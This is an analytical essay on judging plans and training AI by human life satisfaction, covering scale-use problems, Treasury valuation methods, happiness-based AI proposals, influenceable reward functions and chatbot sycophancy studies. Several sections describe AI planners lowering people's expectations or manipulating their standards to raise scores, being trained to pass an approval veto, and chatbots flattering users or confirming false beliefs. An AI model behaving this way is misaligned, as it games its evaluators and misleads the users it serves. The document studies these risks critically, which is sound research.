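Even if the steps on a scale are equal, two people may use different parts of it. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) proposes detecting this with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. Suppose Anna and Ben rate how dark the same three grey squares are, from 0 to 10. Anna answers 2, 5 and 8, and Ben answers 4, 5 and 6, so one of Ben's points covers the same difference in darkness as three of Anna's.

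If they use the life satisfaction scale in the same way, a programme that takes Ben from 5 to 6 helps him as much as one that takes Anna from 5 to 8. The Treasury's method would value Ben's improvement at £13,000 and Anna's at £39,000. Other people may place all their answers a point or two higher than Anna does, which distorts comparisons of levels but not of changes.

In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, Benjamin and colleagues found that people differed substantially in how they used scales, and that these differences were related to demographics. The differences would therefore not cancel out in a large sample, as purely random ones mostly would, so comparing the scores of two groups could be misleading. Calibration questions can correct for some of this if people rate their lives in roughly the way they rate squares, which is plausible for general habits such as avoiding the ends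 of a scale.

Residents of a planned society could answer the same calibration questions after moving in. This would help with some kinds of rescaling, but people could change what they count as a good life and still rate squares exactly as before.

### Whether to take the average at all

Even if the steps are equal and mean the same to everyone, it doesn't follow that every one-point gain is equally valuable. People might think raising someone from 2 to 3 matters more than raising someone from 8 to 9, even when both feel the same improvement.

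Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in the United Kingdom for *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. Participants read about five imaginary people, from one with a job they love and a close family to one who is ill, poor and always lonely, and guessed how satisfied each would be. Then they chose between gambles. Some were personal, such as choosing between a guaranteed life and a medical treatment that might lead to a better life, a worse one or death. In others, participants chose between societies with different averages and amounts of inequality, without knowing what their own position would be.

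Most people were averse to personal risk and even more averse to inequality within a society. Neither attitude was related to their politics. Cooper and colleagues conclude that average life satisfaction is a poor guide to policy, and recommend giving more weight to improvements at the bottom of the scale. If evaluators used the square root to add this weight, they would choose future A over B for ethical reasons, however the steps are spaced.

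The study was small and its choices were hypothetical. People also tend to exaggerate small chances of disaster, which can look like a dislike of risk or inequality. But the finding fits how the Treasury treats money. In its youth programme example, a pound for someone in the poorest fifth of the population counts 2.4 times as much as an unweighted pound. A point of life satisfaction, by contrast, counts the same whoever receives it. This may well overvalue plans that help people who are already doing well.

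### Forecasts without a past

To forecast the score of a plan, an analyst can look up the effects of similar changes in the past. HM Treasury supplies a list, which includes these:

| Change | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| From moderate to mild loneliness | +0.7 |
| From employment to unemployment | −0.46 |
| Work-related worry often or always outside working hours | −0.32 |
| Daytime aircraft noise above 55 decibels | −0.15 |

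If a new town made someone less lonely but left them unemployed, the forecast would be a gain of 0.7 − 0.46 = 0.24 points. That is reasonable for one person who moves to an ordinary town, but it would be a poor forecast for a town where nobody works, because the −0.46, like the German figures, comes from a place where most adults have jobs. The forecast also leaves out the effect of lost income.

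Language models might avoid this problem, because they can forecast life satisfaction for any life that someone describes to them. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*. They gave four leading models information about some 64,000 people in 64 countries, asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction, and compared each prediction with the person's own answer in the World Values Survey. They also compared the models with ordinary statistical methods.

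The models had learned broad patterns, such as that healthier and richer people tend to be more satisfied. But their errors were systematic and were greatest in parts of the world that are underrepresented in their training data. One possible cause the researchers examined is overgeneralisation, in which a model treats two things as having similar effects because the words for them are similar.

Errors of this kind don't cancel out when evaluators average over a population. If a model has learned mostly from countries where money and satisfaction go together, it may predict low scores for the Guatemalan farmers whose reported satisfaction averaged 8.6 with $560 of bought goods each. A planner that relied on the model would try to make them richer, and might break up the villages that had made them satisfied.

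The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's much more capable models may well make smaller errors about living people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested whether giving models findings from the underrepresented regions would help. But a society planned for 2080 is underrepresented in every model's training data, and nobody can supply the missing findings. A better model could reason more carefully about life there, but we could only check its accuracy on societies that have already existed.

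### People predicting their own satisfaction

Evaluators could instead imagine living under the plan and predict how satisfied they would be. People often get such predictions wrong, even for familiar choices. HM Treasury notes that the things people expect to make them happy do not always do so, and that the jobs they take and the neighbourhoods they move to can disappoint them. This is one of its main reasons for using life satisfaction data, since asking people what they would pay for something relies on their predictions.

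The size of the error is hard to measure, but one of the Treasury's examples gives some idea. Anglian Water, a water company, wanted to know how bad it is for customers when their homes flood. One estimate used the life satisfaction of people whose homes had flooded, and another used what customers said they would pay to avoid the risk.

| Type of flood | From life satisfaction | From what people would pay |
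|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Customers may have underestimated how miserable a flood is. But they were asked about the risk of a flood rather than a certain one, which the Treasury thinks may explain part of the gap. The life satisfaction estimates could also be too high if flooded households differed from others in ways the data did not show.

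With colostomies, the error seems to go the other way, as the public rates life with one much lower than patients do. So evaluators can't correct all their forecasts by adding a point, or by subtracting one. They would first have to know whether their error about a strange new feature of life in 2080 was in the same direction as the error about floods or the one about colostomies.

A trial would provide real answers about life satisfaction. HM Treasury suggests piloting policies whose effects are uncertain and changing them between phases. But a trial can mislead if people compare themselves with others. Suppose residents of a trial city become twice as rich as people outside it, and their life satisfaction rises by one point. If half of that rise comes from being richer than others, extending the plan to the whole country would raise satisfaction by only half a point. The Treasury acknowledges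 that its valuation method ignores such comparisons.

### Small changes and large ones

For small changes, the exact method of valuation makes little difference. HM Treasury suggests an extra test when a policy would change someone's satisfaction by more than about 0.5 points in a year. The test calculates what a person would pay for a gain, or would have to receive to accept a loss, on the assumption that each extra pound matters less to people as they get richer. These are the results for someone on £30,673:

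| Change | Payment for a gain | Compensation for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | £4,400 | £5,100 |
| 2 points | £19,600 | £54,400 |

The standard method would value a two-point gain or loss at £26,000. A plan that raised life satisfaction by two points for half of a population and lowered it by two points for the other half would therefore break even under the standard method, but would show a large net loss under the extra test. A transformed society would involve many changes of this size, so the choice between the two methods could decide whether the plan passed.

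Plans for the far future may also affect how many people there are, which a youth programme hardly does. Suppose one plan leads to a million people who rate their lives 8, and another to ten million who rate theirs 2. If the neutral level, at which life is no better than death, is 1, as the Treasury assumes, the first plan produces 7 million WELLBYs a year and the second 10 million. If it is 2, as the British study found, the figures are 6 million and zero. The choice of neutral level changed the lower estimate of the value of a point by less than £2,000, but here it reverses the decision. The Treasury's guidance is not meant for choosing the size of a population, and using it that way would first require settling where the neutral level is.

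Even for children alive today, there is no agreed method. *The C-WELLBY* (2025) finds that children aged 10 and over generally give stable and valid answers, and recommends valuing each point of their life satisfaction at the usual £15,920. Younger children need some other measure, though they would spend most of their lives under a long-term plan.

The method could be reasonably helpful for the first steps of a plan, such as moving a flight path or reducing loneliness in one town. Similar changes have happened before, the people affected are mostly the same before and after, and a forecast of 0.3 points has a fairly definite meaning. The method can't help in the same way with a society in which work, family and the population itself have changed, however precise the forecast looks.

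Evaluators might try to reach a planned future by approving one small step at a time and collecting new answers after each. Every forecast would then rest on recent experience, as the Treasury wants, but the answers would come from people whom the earlier steps had changed. A series of approved steps could lead to a society that the first evaluators would have rejected, and no one could tell from the scores whether those evaluators had been too cautious or the later residents too easily satisfied.

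## Proposals to train AI on human happiness

In the Treasury's method, officials use life satisfaction to judge plans that people drew up for other reasons. Some researchers would go further and make human happiness the goal of the AI system itself. An early proposal came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested two stages:

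1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Build the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewards their behaviour and unhappiness discourages it.

The second kind of machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and act on the predictions. Hibbard preferred this approach to laws such as Isaac Asimov's rule that robots may not injure humans, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might find loopholes. He also warned against making average happiness the only goal, since this could reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted machines to treat people as a mother treats her children, valuing each one and giving the most attention to the one who needs it.

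### Smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, objects that the first stage would not teach a machine what Hibbard wanted it to learn. Suppose people label photographs of smiles as happy, and photographs of frowns, cats and boats as not happy. A machine trained on these photographs could learn to recognise either "a smile on a living person" or "anything shaped like a smile", because both fit all the labels and no photograph shows a smile without a person. If it learned the second and was able to build things out of molecules, it could fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

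Hibbard (2006) replied on several mailing lists that anyone who could build a superintelligence could make it recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. He was right about recognition, since even today's AI systems can easily tell a doll from a person. But a machine can recognise the difference and still not act on it. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a machine might work out what its builders meant by happiness and keep pursuing whatever its training had rewarded.

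Yudkowsky adds that the proposal would fail even if the machine recognised smiles perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can only make people smile by pleasing them, so the proposal appears to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces in a permanent smile. This second objection applies more directly to life satisfaction scores. Interviewing real residents rules out the dolls, but a planner could still produce high scores without the good lives that usually go with them.

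### From smiles to life satisfaction

Hibbard revised the proposal several times. In 2004, he suggested that machines should keep relearning what happiness looks like, with the agreement of the people they already recognised as human. Yudkowsky answered that a machine could then mass-produce things that resembled people agreeing.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, moved much closer to the approval score. He proposed that machines should value people's expressions of long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure, because this leaves each person free to decide what well-being is. He added two safeguards: machines should concentrate on the least happy people, and they should keep counting anyone who dies at the lowest possible level of happiness. The second safeguard removes the incentive to let unhappy people die, as scoring the dead villagers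 at 0 did in the earlier example. Hibbard noticed a problem with the first. If nothing could console one deeply unhappy person, the machines might spend all their efforts on that person and neglect everybody else.

A critic then asked what would stop a machine from finding people's pleasure centres and leaving them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that not all happiness is drug-induced ecstasy. That is true, but a machine could presumably also make people believe their lives are going well, as Nozick's experience machine does.

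By 2012, Hibbard wanted machines to learn people's values in general. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he says that reasonable people would not value a universe full of tiny minds enjoying constant pleasure, and that machines should learn values statistically, as software learns a language from examples of its use. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* describes how this might work. The AI system learns a model of every living person and asks each model to rate a possible future from 0 to 1. It then looks for actions that lead to high ratings, with extra weight on raising the lowest.

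Hibbard saw a serious flaw in this design. If the ratings come from people as they will be in that future, the system can raise the ratings by making people easier to satisfy. He therefore proposed that models of people as they are today explore a simulation of the future and rate it. Only people alive at the start would count, so the system could not raise the ratings by creating new people who were easy to please. Hibbard (2019) still called it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

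### Three proposals from 2026

Recent proposals are more modest than Hibbard's and mostly concern language models. Developers usually train these models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that this rewards whatever pleases users at the time. They want developers to offer at least one opt-in mode designed for users' long-term well-being. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance that somebody is romantically interested in them. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but over several weeks it may keep the user from facing the truth.

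They suggest three kinds of training signal, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

- features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see things from someone else's point of view
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user
- comparisons between whole conversations, which favour those that users regret less.

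Researchers would have to validate users' follow-up answers before developers trained models on them. Users could choose whether the model carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and they could always overrule it. Developers would treat truthfulness and users' control over their own lives as separate goals, set explicit limits on manipulation, and publish the aims of each mode. These precautions are sensible, but validation can only show that low regret went with good outcomes before developers trained a model to reduce regret. The trained model may find ways to reduce regret without improving outcomes.

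*Optimising for Flourishing* covers more of life and aims at whole economies as well as AI products. It combines physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being into a flourishing score, F. Life satisfaction is only one of many indicators of emotional well-being. The proposed objective for an AI system is

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is an ordinary target such as profit or engagement, and α and β are the weights on the two parts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a system that raised Π by 10 and lowered F by 4 would score 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, so it would be rewarded for making people worse off. The proposal is that flourishing should receive more and more of the weight as AI makes goods abundant.

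Even then, gains in one part of F could hide losses in another, so people should normally approve an AI project only on five conditions:

1. Flourishing improves overall, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
2. No important part of it falls below a minimum agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and periods of time.
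5. No feasible alternative does better.

In an imaginary company, AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The company would have to redesign the project before extending it. This protects people much better than a single average would. But the conditions govern people's decisions and are not part of the formula for R, so a system trained on R alone would not have to meet them. According to the proposal, its measure needs real trials before it can serve as an AI system's reward.

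*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Its authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers would follow a system's users for long periods and track their mood, loneliness, independence, skills and resilience to see whether the system helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. Because such studies are slow, the paper also calls for short-term measures that predict flourishing, such as whether users feel more capable or closer to other people.

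Their main safeguard is to let users and communities choose the goals, with many separate bodies overseeing the systems. They also warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise. But the short-term measures are meant to give developers faster feedback, which also makes it easier to train a model to raise the scores themselves. For example, a user who feels more capable after every conversation may still be unable to manage without the model.

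### Three ways from 6 to 8

The equation for rescaling, LS = (h − k)/d, shows why a high score is a risky target. A planner that wants to move an answer from 6 to 8 can change latent satisfaction (h), the bottom of the scale (k) or the size of a step (d):

| What the planner changes | h | k | d | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Makes people more satisfied | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
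| Lowers the whole scale by 2 | 6 | −2 | 1 | (6 + 2)/1 = 8 |
| Shrinks each step by a quarter | 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 6/0.75 = 8 |

The planner could shrink the steps by making people forget that lives above 7.5 on the old scale are possible, so that 7.5 became the new 10. It could lower the whole scale only by making both the worst and the best lives people can imagine worse. If Prati and Senik are right about Ukraine, a war did roughly this in five years, though no one intended it.

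The score would be 8 in all three cases, so a planner that searched only for high scores might well choose whichever took the fewest resources. It could even combine the options so that satisfaction fell to 5 and the scale dropped by 3, and people would again answer 8.

Better measurement could in principle separate h from k and d, but a planner could still raise h itself by teaching people to hope for less.

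Evaluators might try to forbid each trick as they thought of it, starting with drugs, then propaganda, then restrictions on news from abroad. Soares argues that such patches do not work, because they leave the goal unchanged. An AI forbidden to use the best method would look for the closest one still allowed. A list of known harms is therefore likely to be incomplete, though this doesn't make the safeguards of 2026 useless.

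### When influence pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In the usual model of AI training, people have one fixed set of standards, and the system looks for actions that score well by them. In this paper's model, the standards can change over time, partly because of what the system does.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he doesn't want to see them, and he rates the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates every further one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0. The totals then depend on which version of Bob does the judging:

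| Times the system influences Bob | By his initial standards | By his standards at each moment | By his final standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

If Bob judges each step at the time, influencing him scores worse than leaving him alone over one step, the same over two and better over three or more. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which people can move from one set of standards to another but not back. If people's average rating after the change is higher than it could ever be without it, the change raises their total rating over a long enough plan, however much they dislike it at first. For example, a re-education programme might lower life satisfaction by 3 points in its first year and raise it by half a point in every later year. The total would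 be positive from the eighth year, so a system that planned for five years would reject the programme and one that planned for fifty would adopt it.

Judging by Bob's final standards is the most dangerous of the three, because his earlier objections no longer count. The system would influence him even if it could take only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

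In 2012 Hibbard proposed essentially this approach of judging by Bob's initial standards, which looks much safer. It protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his standards, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he ever changes his mind. Relearning his standards every year may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. A planner built in 1850 that judged the future by the standards of its time might have treated votes for women as a failure.

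An AI system that judges by people's initial standards can even end up changing those people. In a second example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. A system that judges by this ambition will persuade him to become one. He then hates the life and rates every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his former self would have approved.

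Asking the residents of an AI-planned society every year whether they are satisfied with their lives means judging the society by their standards at the time. Asking them only at the end means judging it by their final standards. If today's evaluators decide for them, the evaluation uses initial standards. A further complication in that case is that many of the residents have not been born yet.

### Eight rules and what is wrong with them

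Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules for whose standards should count:

| Rule | What the system aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | High ratings by people's standards at each moment | It often pays to make people easier to please |
| Final | High ratings by their standards at the end | Any influence is fine if people end up approving of it |
| Initial | High ratings by their standards at the start | Old standards become permanent, or people end up like Derek |
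| Natural shifts | High ratings by the standards people would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people improve on those standards, and would still persuade Derek |
| Constrained real-time | High ratings at each moment, with no effect on how standards develop | In most of the examples, the system may do nothing |
| Myopic | A high rating for the next step only | The system is less capable and still uses tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
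| Privileged | High ratings by one set of standards that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and people may still end up with other standards |
| Unambiguous improvement | A result that no version of the person would consider worse than having no system | When the versions disagree strongly, the system may do nothing |

The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is the most attractive because nobody has grounds for complaint if every version of Bob that the system could bring about agrees that an action is at least as good as inaction. But in the conspiracy example, the original Bob objects to any influence, so the system has to leave him alone. A plan for a whole society would almost certainly face at least one such objection. It would also be hard to say what "no system" means once AI runs much of the economy.

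Carroll and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible to identify bad influence from the pattern of ratings. Someone who dreads therapy and is later grateful for it could give the same ratings as Bob. Most people would approve of the therapist and condemn the system that showed Bob conspiracy theories, because they know what happened as well as the ratings.

Another approach is to ask people which changes to their own values they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such wishes to their model. In 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguished guidance that users authorise to help them live up to their deeper goals from goals that somebody else sets for them. This approach would count in favour of the therapist, but it works less well for children born in a planned city, because their schooling will have shaped their answers before anyone can ask them.

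The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system has perfect information about how people's standards will change. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, since the rules conflict even with that information. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose standards should count. An AI system might do the same, although few human helpers can change the standards of a whole population.

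### Governments and other targets

A government can corrupt a happiness score without AI. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer argue that once a national happiness index becomes an official target, the government has an incentive to manipulate it, and citizens have an incentive to misreport their happiness to influence policy. Neither has much reason to do so while the index is only a statistic. Frey and Stutzer would rather use happiness research to improve the institutions through which people pursue happiness in their own way.

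A ministry that needed a better result could, for instance, switch from face-to-face interviews to phone calls, which tends to raise reported life satisfaction. An independent statistics office can prevent much of this because it controls the wording, the sample and the publication of the results. But it would not protect the score from a planner that changes the respondents themselves.

One alternative is an objective that does not depend on people's approval. In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed that AI systems should increase people's power, meaning their ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. Their measure gives extra weight to people with little power. A planner with this objective has less to gain from persuading a woman that she doesn't want to leave the city. Leaving is still a goal she might have, so locking the gate lowers her power whether or not she minds.

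It is hard to decide which goals to count and how much each one matters. Depending on the weights, a city with a thousand hobbies and no vote could score higher than one with ten hobbies and a vote. Some people's goals also conflict, as when one neighbour wants silence and another wants to play the drums. Nor do more options always make people happier. The patients who could hope to have their colostomy reversed became less satisfied than those who could not. Heitzig and Potham recommend maximising power only softly, so that a system favours actions that score well without always taking the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage if the measure is wrong, but people still have to choose which goals it includes.

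### A veto instead of a target

The approval test is less ambitious than Hibbard's proposal. The planner might aim at something else, such as low cost or good health, and people would use the satisfaction forecast only to reject bad plans. This removes some of the planner's incentive to raise the score. If the pass mark is 7.5, a planner gains nothing by pushing the score from 8 to 10, and it has no reason to influence people if its plan would pass anyway.

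A planner that hasn't been told to maximise satisfaction still has a reason to lower people's expectations when its plan would otherwise fail the test. Suppose its cheapest plan scores 7, which is too low to pass. Better housing would raise the score to a passing 7.5 for £10 billion, while a school curriculum that taught children to expect less would do it for £1 billion, so a planner that has to keep costs down would choose the curriculum.

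Repeated attempts also weaken a veto. In the first section's example, a bad plan had a 20% chance of passing. If a planner can submit ten versions of such a plan, each with an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If developers also train the planner on which of its plans passed, they are training it to pass the veto, and its later plans will tend to share the features that helped earlier ones pass.

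Even a planner that is not trying to influence anyone can cause the same problem if evaluators pick the plan with the highest score. Imagine that one plan in 1,000 happens to lower people's standards, and that such plans score higher than all the others. The chance of choosing one then depends on how many plans the evaluators compare:

| Number of plans | Chance that the highest score comes from lower standards |
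|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

An AI system could easily generate 10,000 plans, so evaluators who wanted the highest score would almost certainly get a plan that lowered people's standards. As in the vault example, this could happen without anyone understanding why the plan scored well.

Evaluators could reduce the risk by choosing at random among the plans that pass. If 200 out of 1,000 plans pass and one of them works by lowering people's standards, they would have a 0.5% chance of picking it, but they would also give up most of their chance of getting the best plan that doesn't. Choosing at random doesn't protect them if the planner has already searched for plans that pass, because most of the 200 may then work by lowering standards. Hiding the forecasts from the planner and allowing it only a few attempts would also help.

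## Chatbots that users rate highly

Chatbots offer some evidence of what happens when people's approval guides an AI system. Many let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers use the ratings to train new models and to decide whether to release them. A thumbs-up differs from a life satisfaction score because it takes a second to give and concerns a single conversation. Someone can be grateful for help with a tax form while being deeply unhappy with their life. But evaluators who approved plans based on forecasts of life satisfaction would rely on much the same assumption as these developers, that people approve of what is good for them.

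### Advice that people liked

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might have led users away from the facts or from their own values. They took 1.5 million consumer conversations from a week in December 2025 and had language models read them, to protect users' privacy. One model set aside conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work. A stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of potential distortion:

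- Reality distortion: the chatbot may give the user false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirmed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, for example by accepting its verdict that a partner is toxic.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by having the chatbot write every message to someone they are dating.

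Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. Even so, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. If we include moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

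To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to over 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table shows how often users gave a thumbs-up, compared with the rate across all rated conversations.

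| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | More often | More often |
| Value judgement | More often | Much less often |
| Action | More often | Much less often |

The reversal in the last two rows is less informative than it looks. A conversation can only show that advice turned out badly if the user returns and says so, and many of the signs of this were expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me". People who regret following a chatbot's advice tend to give it a thumbs-down.

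The first row is more worrying. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that the chatbot had confirmed, and most of them kept those beliefs. They thought the chatbot had helped them discover the truth and therefore deserved a thumbs-up.

These results have several limits. The grades mostly measure potential rather than actual harm. For example, a user who asks for a break-up message may get one that expresses exactly what they feel. The model's grades were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so it could easily have confused mild cases with moderate ones. Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly graded one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

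The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject, so a preference for personal conversations over failed attempts at fixing code could explain at most part of it.

They also tested whether training would make the problem worse. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, and use its scores to reward the chatbot. The researchers used 360 artificial prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. They then had a preference model pick the best of two replies, the best of four and so on. If it favoured replies that took over the user's judgement, it would have picked them more often as the number of candidates grew.

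Their share of the wins hardly changed. This is a better result than the thumbs-up ratings suggested, and it counts against the idea that searching harder for approval always makes the result worse. But the preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, and it still didn't reduce the share of such replies. A model trained only on users' ratings might well have increased it.

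### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. (Sycophancy in a chatbot is the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them.) OpenAI finished releasing the new version on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

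During training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to write more replies like the ones that score well. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

For example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from the user, while a flattering reply gets 5 from the main signal and 9 from the user.

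| Weight on the user's rating | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply beats the honest one only when the weight on the user's rating exceeds about 43%, so a developer who raised the weight gradually would see no change in the winning reply before that point.

The tests before the release did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated tests had good results, but none of them checked for sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings and habits, compared with those of other users, suggested that they liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good response from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

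OpenAI had therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, much as if developers had trained a planner to pass the evaluators' veto. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model in a different way.

In this case, OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Users' ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

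Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases for bad behaviour even if the metrics looked good. Anthropic studied how often Claude excessively praised people who asked for guidance about their lives, found that it mostly didn't, and used the results in training later models. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would bring the training signal much closer to a life satisfaction score.

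### Six months with Claude

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examines how Claude users' lives are going. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of how they used Claude. It asked how satisfied they were with their lives, how capable they felt, how well they knew themselves and how close they were to other people.

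Just under 70% said in March that their lives were going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public. Over the next six months, life satisfaction barely moved. An article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), reports that self-knowledge and relationships were also roughly unchanged, but that the average for capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. A fall of that size is what we would see if nine people in 100 answered one step lower. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the fall was three times as large, at 0.27 points. (Faisal gives this as the fall in the whole capability score, while 凤凰网 ties it to a single question about learning new skills.)

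Anthropic also interviewed users. A quarter of the youngest group said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. The skills people named most often included writing code line by line and thinking for themselves. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill takes power away from people only if they need it to understand the world or act on their values. On this view, a programmer who no longer types out every line may have lost less than someone who can no longer think a problem through alone.

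The results do not show that Claude caused the decline. People who used it more over the six months did not feel less capable, and if anything felt slightly more capable. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less capable for a while. The steady life satisfaction score likewise does not show that Claude was harmless, since Claude might have lowered satisfaction while something else raised it.

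How much people used the Claude app had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Whether they used AI deliberately or out of habit was more strongly related to them. Deliberate use had a correlation of 0.36 with self-knowledge (about 13% of the variation) but only 0.17 with life satisfaction (about 3%). If habitual use is bad for people, a developer who looked only at life satisfaction would have missed most of the evidence. But the correlations could also arise because people who know themselves well find it easier to use AI deliberately.

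The company was studying its own customers, with questions it had written itself. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher whom Faisal quotes from Al Jazeera, pointed out that the company could fairly easily have used established measures instead. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson also noted the conflict of interest, but thought the findings about time spent on AI were plausible. A less reassuring study, led by Harvard researchers, found that people who used AI every day were 30% more likely to have at least moderate depression, although depressed people may also turn to AI more often.

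A more serious weakness is that only 28% of the first group answered the second survey. People who had given up on Claude or were having a hard time may have been less likely to reply. If life satisfaction had stayed the same among those who answered but fallen by 0.2 points among the rest, the whole group's average would have fallen by 0.14 points.

### Two weeks without a chatbot

Randomised trials avoid the problem that people who choose to use AI more may differ from those who use it less. MIT Media Lab ran one of the larger trials, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. It compared chatbot personalities, ways of talking to the chatbot and kinds of use, but was not designed to compare using a chatbot with not using one.

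Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, made the second comparison by taking chatbots away. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and practical questions. About half had to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked the common assistants' websites and checked whether people had used ChatGPT anyway.

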